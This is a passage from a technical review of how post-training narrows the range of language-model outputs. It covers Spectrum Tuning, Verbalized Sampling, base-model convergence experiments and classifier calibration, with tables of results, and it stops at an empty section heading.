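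Another option is to train a model to give several different answers in one response, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) does with reinforcement learning. In a medical diagnosis task, models trained to give more answers per response, from two up to five, found more distinct correct diagnoses. The paper also mentions a concurrent project that extends RLCR to probabilities for a whole set of answers.

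In the survey example, such a model could write "A 60%, B 30%, C 10%" every time, and ordinary software could draw replies in those proportions. The simulated survey would then have the right distribution, even though the model's own samples would be identical. Training could apply a proper scoring rule to all three numbers, using one real respondent's reply at a time as the outcome. This method only works when the model can list the plausible answers. A request for a story has too many to list, so the variety has to come from the model's own sampling.

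## Spectrum Tuning: post-training a base model to keep its range of answers

For stories and other requests with too many answers to list, a developer could post-train the base model, whose token probabilities are broadest, in a way that keeps its range of answers. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models also started from the base model, but most of them learned little. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead used SFT, whose log loss is a proper scoring rule, on data with many valid answers to each prompt.

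*Spectrum Tuning* trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each trained model with the original base model and the developer's instruction-tuned assistant.

### Coverage, matching and steerability

Sorensen and colleagues want a model to cover the valid answers, so that repeated sampling produces many different ones. They also want it to match a target distribution, such as the 60/30/10 split in the survey example. A model that gave each reply a third of the time would cover all three but misrepresent how often respondents chose each one.

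The remaining aim is in-context steerability, the ability to shift the distribution in response to new information in the prompt. For example, a model given ten film ratings by one user has to combine information it couldn't have learned in training with what it learned about viewers in general. Three examples of translated sentences, by contrast, mostly elicit a skill the model already has.

Existing instruction-tuned models are often worse at this than their base models. In 76 comparisons of accuracy on such tasks, they were significantly worse in 35 and better in only 7. On ordinary capability tests that also put examples in the prompt, they were better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2, so instruction tuning hadn't damaged the use of examples in general.

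### Training on many answers to one description

The training and test data, called Spectrum Suite, combine more than 40 sources into over 90 tasks. Some tasks record how particular people voted, rated films or answered opinion surveys. Others are collections of interchangeable texts, such as haikus and quiz questions, or of random outcomes, such as coin flips, card draws and samples from standard probability distributions. The suite has about 50,000 sequences, 38,800 of them for training. Votes from Polis, an online tool for public consultations, make up nearly a fifth of the training sequences. The test tasks come from separate sources.

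The software builds each training sequence as follows:

1. It picks a task and writes a short description, such as "Output a random country in Asia".
2. It adds examples from that task in random order. Each has an output and, where the task needs one, an input such as the survey question.
3. In 20% of sequences, it leaves out the description.
4. The model predicts the text, but only the outputs and the markers that end them count towards the loss. Without a description, the first output doesn't count either, because nothing indicates what it should be.

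For a description $z$, inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_j$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_j \ln p(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j)$$

Special markers label the parts as description, input and output, replacing the system, user and assistant roles of a chat.

This teaches a distribution because the average loss on the first output, across many sequences with the same description, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each output comes first. If a list of 48 countries is reshuffled for each sequence, each country comes first equally often, so the model does best by giving each a probability of 1/48. Ordinary instruction tuning uses the same loss, but its data usually contain one response per prompt, so the best fit can be very narrow. Sorensen and colleagues made only one pass through the data because repeated passes would let the model memorize particular outputs.

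### Predicting one person's survey answers

The model learns steerability from the later outputs in a sequence. One test sequence, from the World Values Survey, lists one respondent's answers in random order. The respondent has no confidence at all in the press and worries a good deal about a terrorist attack. The model must then predict how happy they are, and the recorded answer is "Not very happy".

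A simplified case shows what a good prediction requires. Suppose half of all respondents are distrustful and answer "none at all" to 60% of questions about confidence in institutions, while the other half do so 10% of the time. For a new respondent, the best estimate is 35%. If they have no confidence in the press, the chance that they belong to the distrustful half rises to 0.30/0.35, or 86%. The best estimate for their answer about parliament is then

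$$0.86 \times 0.60 + 0.14 \times 0.10 \approx 0.53$$

A second "none at all" would raise it to 59%. On the parliament question, the expected log loss is 0.69 for a model that estimates 53%, 0.76 for one that ignores the first answer and stays at 35%, and 1.44 for one that moves to 95%. Training therefore discourages both ignoring the first answer and overreacting to it.

Sorensen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sequences, with up to 21 earlier answers in the prompt. Three versions of Gemma predicted the exact answer about equally often, with accuracies of 42.1% for the base model, 40.4% for the instruction-tuned model and 42.6% after Spectrum Tuning. Their log losses, in the same order, were 1.50, 4.10 and 1.36. A loss of 4.10 means the model typically assigned a probability of under 2% to the answer the person actually gave, compared with about 26% for a loss of 1.36. The instruction-tuned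 model therefore did worse mainly because it was too confident in its wrong predictions.

### Loss and calibration on new tasks

Spectrum Tuning had lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. The table averages the losses over the three model families. The second column gives the loss of a model that splits all its probability evenly among the options.

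| What the model predicts | Even guess | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey answers | varies | 1.60 | 3.40 | 1.42 |
| Agreement with policy statements | 1.95 | 2.57 | 7.45 | 2.14 |
| Whether a number fits a set | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.63 |
| Preferred chatbot response | 1.39 | 1.62 | 3.70 | 1.39 |
| Preferred flight | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.80 | 1.10 |

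On the four tasks with a fixed number of options, the base models had a higher loss than guessing evenly among the options would give, and the Spectrum-Tuned models clearly beat even guessing on only one task. Putting probability on text outside the list of options raises the loss, so much of the improvement may come from learning to stay within the list. Accuracy changed much less, with Spectrum Tuning matching the base model in 10 comparisons, improving on it in 3 and doing worse in 2. On free-text tasks, its loss matched the base model's in 28 of 33 comparisons.

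Spectrum-Tuned models had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their bases in all 10 of their comparisons. The next table shows ECE averaged over the five tasks.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

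The improvement over the base was small for Gemma and Qwen, whose base models were already well calibrated. Llama's instruction-tuned version was better calibrated than its base. The prompts may partly explain this, because the experimenters used the format that gave each instruction-tuned model its best results. This was the base model's plain format for Llama and a chat format with detailed instructions for Gemma and Qwen.

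### Variety and validity

To measure coverage, the team wrote 22 tasks whose answers software can check, such as naming a US state or generating a prime number. Each model answered each task 100 times at temperature 1. The table gives the average number of different valid answers per task, which the paper calls the yield. The yield can't reach 100 on every task, because some tasks, such as naming a day of the week, have fewer than 100 valid answers.

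| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When the prompt contained only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid. Over 70% of the instruction-tuned models' answers were valid, but they were repetitive, and Gemma and Qwen gave only five or six different valid answers in 100 attempts. More than 60% of the Spectrum-Tuned models' answers were valid, and about half of those were distinct. But with three examples in the prompt, the base models came within about five answers of the Spectrum-Tuned models, so a developer who can supply a few good examples gains much less from Spectrum Tuning.

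Temperature doesn't explain these results. The team repeated the test at eight temperatures from 0.5 to 10. With each model at its best temperature, Spectrum Tuning still had the highest yield in eight of nine combinations of model family and prompt.

Human annotators also judged Gemma's answers to 200 open-ended chat prompts. On 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of variety, Spectrum Tuning produced significantly more distinct valid answers than either alternative. On the other 100, it did about as well as the base model given examples of chat. Many of those prompts had exact requirements, such as "In five words", which the Spectrum-Tuned model often missed.

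### Matching human response distributions

A high yield doesn't require the right frequencies, so Sorensen and colleagues tested those separately on seven datasets, most of them about human opinions or judgments. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

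The score is 0 for identical distributions. It averaged 0.083 for the base models, 0.228 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. In 21 comparisons with the base models, Spectrum Tuning did better in 10, tied in 10 and did worse in one. The scores leave out probability on invalid answers, so they understate a practical advantage of Spectrum Tuning. The base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

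A divergence of 0.069 is still substantial. In the earlier survey example, the overconfident model's 90/8/2 split diverges from the true 60/30/10 by 0.064 with natural logarithms, or 0.092 with base-2 logarithms. Some of the measured error comes from the targets, which are estimates from limited samples. In one example from the UK data, every frequency is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 respondents.

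The largest gains were on a task about drawing colored balls from an urn, where Llama's divergence fell from 0.124 to 0.032. This dataset was not used in training, but the training data include similar problems with coins, cards and other random draws. The gains were smaller on GlobalOpinionQA, which has survey results from many countries. Gemma's divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 and Llama's from 0.108 to 0.091, while Qwen's was almost unchanged.

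### The cost in helpfulness and safety

After Spectrum Tuning, a model's general abilities are close to its base model's and well below a finished assistant's. The table again averages over the three families. AlpacaEval 2 uses another language model to judge chat responses, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
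| AlpacaEval 2 | 14.7 | 47.2 | 13.3 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 49% | 82% | 50% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45% | 59% | 47% |
| GPQA | 28% | 37% | 28% |

The loss of helpfulness is therefore large for anyone who wants a general assistant. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that giving the best single chat response may be fundamentally in tension with giving a wide range of responses. If so, developers would need separate models or a way to combine them.

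The Spectrum Tuning team didn't measure safety behaviour. Like base models, the tuned models always try to follow the description and examples, whatever the content. The team argues that releasing them adds no fundamentally new risk because the base versions are already public. A company with a more dangerous base model would have to change the method, for example by teaching refusals, and nobody has yet shown how well refusal training combines with Spectrum Tuning.

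### Starting model, data or loss

Sorensen and colleagues applied the same training to the instruction-tuned models, which is the most informative test for a developer choosing a starting point. They also varied the data and which tokens count towards the loss.

| Training | JS divergence | Yield, description only | Yield, description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from the base | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
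| Standard, from the instruction-tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |
| From the base, loss on first output only | 0.067 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| From the base, loss on last output only | 0.103 | 17.1 | 39.6 |
| From the base, loss on all text | 0.075 | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| From the base, 3,900 Spectrum sequences | 0.086 | 21.8 | 40.8 |
| From the base, 3,900 capability sequences | 0.111 | 12.7 | 39.5 |

Spectrum Tuning worked almost as well starting from the instruction-tuned model as from the base model. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when starting from the base. With only a description, the yield rose from 11.7 to 33.4, about 87% of the way to the result from the base. Multiple-choice loss ended 8% higher than from the base. Much of the distribution that instruction tuning had hidden could therefore be recovered without returning to the base model.

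This recovery took only about 19 weight updates, from one pass over 38,800 sequences with 2,048 sequences per update. Either the narrowing was easy to reverse, or the new description format took the models out of their usual way of answering. We can't tell which, because the results don't include a measure of how varied the same models' answers were in their ordinary chat format. They also don't include measures of helpfulness or instruction following. If the models kept those abilities, a developer could have an assistant and a good survey simulator in one model.

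Changing which tokens counted toward the loss had the effects expected from the method. When only the last output counted, the model got no practice at answering from the description alone, and its yield in that setting fell by more than half. The model did well from a description when only the first output counted, but it gained less from examples.

The data mattered too. Training on 3,900 Spectrum sequences gave better results than training on the same number of sequences from capability tests with single correct answers. But if the batch size was unchanged, each of these runs had only about two weight updates, so the comparison is weak evidence about longer training. All the experiments used log loss, and the team didn't try DPO or reinforcement learning on the same data, so the contribution of the objective is untested.

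The format markers were new to the base models, so even in the standard version, the team copied the markers' initial embeddings, the numbers that represent them inside the model, from the instruction-tuned versions. When the team instead used the base model's own embeddings for angle brackets, the divergence improved slightly, to 0.063, but the yield with a description and examples fell to 33.0, well below the untrained base's 44.2. With so few updates, the models probably had little chance to learn what the markers meant.

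Training with more updates increased variety but made predictions somewhat worse. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 256 raised the yield from a description alone to 45.9, but also raised multiple-choice loss by 9%. Sorensen and colleagues concluded that the original models had been undertrained. They haven't tested the method on models larger than 14 billion weights.

### Evidence from 2026

Sorensen and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Other researchers have supported the paper's account of what instruction tuning does. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models matched human survey data less closely than their base models did in every model family the researchers could compare. The gap grew at each successive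 post-training stage. When the researchers repeatedly gave a model the same invented respondent and question, it returned the same answer every time on more than half of the items.

However, the same models could describe the distribution accurately. Asking for it in a single call more than halved the error compared with simulating respondents one at a time. For surveys with a short list of options, this may be cheaper than any retraining. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to sample from the distributions they state.

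Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* how much the result of training depends on the data. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 using SFT with the usual log loss on everyday decisions that divide people along cultural lines, such as whether to put individual choice or group loyalty first. The training answers always took the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the opposite perspective.

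This test of steerability differs from the one in Spectrum Tuning because the prompt states the perspective, so the model doesn't have to infer it from examples. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer match answers to perspectives. Further training on that matching task alone restored much of the steerability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. This kind of damage may therefore also be repairable without the base model.

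Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to combine a target distribution with reinforcement learning. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training maximizes the reward while keeping the model close to those frequencies. If the match is exact, the probability of a response $y$ that expresses perspective $s$ is

$$\pi(y) = q(s)\,\pi^*(y \mid s)$$

where $q(s)$ is the chosen frequency and $\pi^*$ is the ordinary optimum with a KL penalty. The reward still decides which responses are best within each perspective, but no longer decides how common the perspective is. In their experiments, the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the answers on another closer to the target.

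*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the frequencies more directly, by training the model to produce special steering tokens with the required probabilities and to write a response that fits each token. On six datasets, this controlled the output distribution better than prompting or DPO. In both this method and the previous one, the developer must choose the frequencies in advance, whereas Spectrum Tuning is meant to let the model infer them from a description.

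Training on survey data doesn't guarantee a realistic spread of answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 70B that was then fine-tuned on the World Values Survey showed no variation on one question where people differ substantially. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning on earlier surveys raised the average variance of the simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among real respondents. But statistical tests still found a difference between the simulated and human distributions on at least 21 of the 22 questions, compared with 20 before fine-tuning.

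## How narrow base models already are

Base models are usually broader than the assistants trained from them, but recent experiments show that they also strongly favour some outputs, and that their apparent breadth depends heavily on the prompt. This matters for Spectrum Tuning and the conditional KL penalty because both are based on the premise that the base model's distribution is broad and worth keeping.

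### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests models on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. It compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's Instruct versions and three stages of Tülu 3.

The simplest task was to name a random whole number from 0 to 10, which each model did 1,500 times. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly. The post-trained models favoured 7, and Llama Instruct gave it most of the time. Raising the temperature didn't make the post-trained models' answers as even as the base models', because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers. However, 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training may have exaggerated an existing preference.

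The models also played two games against a program that could read their probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the program played the move most likely to beat the model's next one. In hide-and-seek, it searched whichever of the seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
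|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, final | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Llama Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

The base models did best in every column but were still far from random. The program found the 8B base model in 33% of hide-and-seek rounds, compared with 14% for a player who hides at random.

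In a small poetry contest between three of the 70B models, human judges chose a base model poem as the most original on all four topics. They never chose one as the most pleasant, and only once as their favourite. Across the poems, preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08). Preference tuning rewards what people prefer, so it may do little to preserve originality.

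### What fine-tuning can add

In a later paper, *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) attribute more of the convergence to pretraining. A model converges when its answers to an open-ended request keep returning to the same idea. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 requests from two sizes each of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The average cosine similarity between answers was already 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT, and it ended at 0.81 to 0.84.

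This comparison left out the base models, so it can't show whether SFT caused the convergence. The later stages also mattered more than the similarities suggest. In the 8B Tülu model, the average distance between answers (one minus the similarity) fell by a third during DPO, from 0.294 to 0.198.

One experiment tested what SFT contributes by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is what the topic is compared to. None of the 30 metaphors was about the five test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model then wrote 100 metaphors for each test topic. On average, the most common vehicle for a topic appeared in 39% of its metaphors, and time was usually a river. The fine-tuning examples hadn't taught these pairings, so the model's preference for them probably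 came from pretraining.

Next, they added one metaphor per test topic to the training data and trained a separate model for each kind of addition.

| Vehicle in the added metaphor | How often the trained model used it |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common choice | 1–12% |
| A food, as in "Time is a sandwich" | 0% |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it. This holds for a single example, even after 14 passes through the data. But the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it, which were less than 1% of the training examples. Commercial SFT datasets can contain thousands of similar answers from one teacher model, and this experiment doesn't rule out that such answers introduce convergence.

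The food metaphors also made the model use its usual metaphors less, an effect the paper doesn't discuss. This happened when the experimenters repeated the test with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The usual metaphors' average share fell from 43% to 26%, and for nostalgia it fell from 79% to 32%, although the model still never copied a food metaphor. Each figure comes from one training run, but the drop is a reason to doubt the paper's suggestion that more varied SFT data might not help much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out too diverse for their target, and that SFT can move diversity towards the target from either direction.

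### Narrowing a base model with a prompt

Fortier and colleagues also made base models converge without training them. They used a plain prompt, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and a second version that put the assistant-style opening "Sure! Happy to help." before it. The table shows the most common vehicle with this opening.

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
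| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

The averages, from 41% to 46%, are close to the fine-tuned Llama model's 39%. With the plain prompt, the answers were more varied, including comparisons of time to a rubber band and a worm. But many of those answers didn't follow the metaphor format, so the software couldn't always identify the vehicle, and some of the variety may be noise.

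*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found a similar effect with a more general measure, the branching factor, which estimates how many next tokens are plausible at each step. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token. Post-training typically reduced it by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A short assistant-style opening also quickly lowered the branching factor in base models.

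These results don't contradict West and Potts, because a base model imitates many kinds of writer and the prompt affects which one it imitates. Suppose a base model takes the plain prompt as 10% likely to come from an assistant, who would call time a river 87% of the time, and 90% likely to come from someone else, who would do so 10% of the time. It then writes "river" with probability

$$0.10 \times 0.87 + 0.90 \times 0.10 \approx 0.18$$

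If "Sure! Happy to help." raises the probability that the writer is an assistant to 95%, the chance of "river" rises to 83%. The model is still broad across all writers, but it is narrow when it imitates an assistant, as most developers want it to.

Example metaphors in the prompt can also narrow or widen the answers. When Fortier and colleagues gave Llama three well-known metaphors as examples, 99% of its answers for time were "river" or "thief". With three less conventional examples, those two made up 29%, and the rest were spread over 26 other vehicles. A developer who uses a base model for variety should therefore choose unusual examples.

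A base model also has several sets of preferences, and the SFT data seem to select among them. On three of the five topics, Llama's favourite metaphor with the assistant-style opening differed from its favourite after SFT. For language, it changed from a bridge to a map. Fortier and colleagues tested only metaphors in this detail, so the results may differ for other tasks.

### Why preference tuning favours the typical answer

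Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, explain how preference tuning could amplify a base model's favourites even if the reward model predicted the raters perfectly. People tend to like familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. It describes the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, the base model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ measures how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Inserting this reward into the earlier tilting formula gives

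$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally good answers, any positive $\alpha$ therefore sharpens the base distribution, just as a lower temperature would.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct and checked whether the more typical one got a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 when they used the Llama 3.1 405B base model to measure typicality and 0.65 when they used the GLM 4.5 base model. Raters favoured typical text, perhaps partly because it was clearer or better organized, which a correctness score wouldn't capture.

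Even a slight preference in the base model can become dominant this way. If the base model gives 7 a probability of 15% and each of the other ten numbers 8.5%, then $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$ raise 7 to about 82%. This figure is only an illustration, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Typicality bias can't explain narrowing during SFT, which doesn't use preference ratings.

### Asking for several answers at once

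The paper's remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, is to ask the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a varied list. The table gives semantic diversity as a percentage, averaged over several commercial and open models, with 30 answers per request.

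| Prompt asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list without probabilities produced 59% to 89% of the gain from Verbalized Sampling. An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage from the probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, asking GPT-4o for all of them covered 92.8% with up to 100 answers, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

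A high diversity score also doesn't require many different answers. If a model gave the same five jokes in all six lists, 83% of the pairs among its 30 answers would still differ. Five different answers may be enough for a user who wants a few suggestions, but not for a developer who needs hundreds of stories.

Stated probabilities are more useful than a plain list when frequencies matter. A list of US states, for example, names each one once, which makes them all look equally common. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities for the states had a KL divergence of 0.139 from their estimated frequencies in a large web corpus, compared with 0.438 for a plain list and 0.542 for 50 separate requests. This is one simple question, but the result agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models describe survey distributions better than they sample from them.

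### Whether the alternatives survive post-training

If a prompt can bring back alternatives, post-training hasn't erased them. *Verbalized Sampling* measured this on Tülu 3 70B. The base model's diversity was 22.5%. After DPO, it was 5.3% with an ordinary prompt and about 15% with Verbalized Sampling. The paper describes this as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but outputs from the ordinary prompt already retained 24% of it, so Verbalized Sampling recovered about 56% of the lost diversity.

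More than half of the apparent loss therefore came from how the experimenters prompted the models. Similarly, Spectrum Tuning restored much of the range of instruction-tuned models with about 19 weight updates. But some of the loss is harder to undo. *BARE* (2025) reports that prompting can't fully close the gap between post-trained and base models, and that it gave no meaningful improvement in writing varied emails.

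This result is compatible with the Olmo 3 study, in which Karouzos and colleagues restored little diversity on most tasks by suppressing the reasoning. A model that skips its reasoning still has to give one answer, which can still be its most likely one, whereas Verbalized Sampling prompts it for several. Both results are possible because the same weights can encode many alternatives and still strongly favour one.

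Model size may also have contributed to the difference. Verbalized Sampling raised diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in large commercial models as in smaller ones, so Olmo 3 7B might regain less than Tülu 3 70B did.

### What narrows a model before post-training

Pretraining leaves a model about as uncertain as its training text warrants. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that at the end of pretraining, the average entropy of OLMo 2 and Pythia models equalled their average log loss on the training mixture. The reason is similar to the one for calibration on short answers. If the two averages differed, changing the temperature would lower the loss, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements.

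A final training stage on more uniform text should therefore make the model more certain about text of that kind. This is a particular concern in midtraining, which often includes instructions or synthetic answers. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) provides some evidence from models that learn to call software functions. After these models were midtrained, much of the early fall in entropy had already happened before reinforcement learning began. Part of this fall came from the removal of formatting errors, not the loss of valid alternatives.

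*Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) describes small models midtrained on large amounts of synthetic text and calls them "less flexible" because they specialize over so many tokens. The paper observes this but does not measure diversity. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) has a better design for measuring it, because it varies the midtraining data, including one mixture of instructions, while keeping the model family and later fine-tuning the same. Sampling answers from each midtrained model would show how much the instructions narrow the model.

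Synthetic text can be repetitive even when each example is good. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) cites earlier analyses that found duplicates and biases when developers simply generated more of it. In the Verbalized Sampling experiments, the Qwen3-4B base model's average accuracy fell from 40.7% to 34.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time. When the problems came from the Verbalized Sampling prompt instead, accuracy rose to 45.5%. In *BARE*, a base model writes varied drafts and a post-trained model improves them. This produced better training data than either model alone.

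Chatbot answers on the web could narrow base models in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. The closest evidence is about test questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that web scraping can bring benchmark questions into training data, and that suspected contamination of the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models complicated much early research on RLVR. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other base models to converge. They suggest that it may have seen more assistant-like text, though they didn't examine its training data.

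### Finding a base model, or doing without one

A developer who wants to avoid these influences needs a checkpoint from before midtraining. Arcee AI, an American company, has released one for a model with 400 billion weights. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announcement describes three checkpoints from the same run:

- TrueBase, after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data
- Trinity-Large-Base, after 17 trillion tokens, including midtraining
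- Trinity-Large-Preview, a lightly post-trained chat model

Comparing TrueBase with Trinity-Large-Base could help show how midtraining affects diversity, although the later checkpoint was also trained on more ordinary text. VentureBeat describes TrueBase as a rare kind of release, since developers typically add instruction data late in pretraining. Arcee has also released a smaller early checkpoint, *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, with 26 billion weights.

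AI2 publishes Olmo 3 checkpoints from every stage of training. Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba have released the base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Mistral-7B and several Qwen3 models, so many of the experiments above use them. A developer should still check the training description for instruction data and sample some answers before relying on a base model's breadth.

When only the post-trained weights are available, as with Qwen 3 32B, the developer can apply Spectrum Tuning to the post-trained model. With a closed model, the developer can either ask for several answers with probabilities or have another company's base model write drafts for the closed model to edit. These methods can increase variety, but the developer can't measure how much the closed model has narrowed without its own base model for comparison.

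## Fine-tuned and from-scratch classifiers compared

All the repairs so far started from a trained model. A developer could also start from random weights, but large language models take too much computing to train twice just to compare their calibration. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B once took about 1.4 million processor-hours. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and Mitliagkas, 2023) evaluated 100 pretrained image models with a little over 120,000. The direct comparisons between fine-tuning and training from scratch therefore come mostly from small classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list.

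### What pretraining adds to a classifier

Earlier work had shown that image models trained from scratch could often perform as well as pretrained ones. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) looked for other benefits of pretraining. It compared the two kinds of model on calibration, recognizing unfamiliar inputs, handling images altered to fool them, and learning from data with wrong labels or very few examples of some classes. Pretraining produced large gains in these tests even though it didn't necessarily improve the usual classification scores, so the better calibration was probably not just a result of higher accuracy.

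Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, found that this calibration benefit shrinks when the fine-tuning task is far from the pretraining task. A plausible reason is that the network then has to learn more from the small fine-tuning dataset. For example, a network pretrained on everyday photographs has learned to detect fur and wheels, which helps less with X-rays.

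The broadest recent comparison is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including recognizing animals, assessing mammograms and detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned large pretrained image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, adding BioMedCLIP, an encoder for biomedical images, for the medical tasks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on realistically different data, such as scans from another machine.

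The fine-tuned models were better calibrated on both kinds of data. They also did better on the changed data than from-scratch models whose confidence the team had corrected with one of the best available methods. A separate test indicated that pretraining, not the larger size of the pretrained models, was responsible.

The advantage was clearest in the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, so some of it reflects more accurate answers rather than better calibration. The results don't contradict Mohta and Raffel, because the averages for the medical tasks include BioMedCLIP, whose pretraining data were closer to those tasks. The benefit of pretraining can also shrink without disappearing as the pretraining data become less similar to the task.

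Even with pretraining, fine-tuned models were better calibrated on changed data when Roschewitz and colleagues fitted a temperature on validation images mixed with unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten validation images. This was true even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. On familiar data, the method sometimes made calibration worse. Averaging the predictions of three models also improved calibration, and averaging three fine-tuned models gave the best calibration overall. Adding the textures often made these averages less well calibrated.

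### A prior that asks for uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

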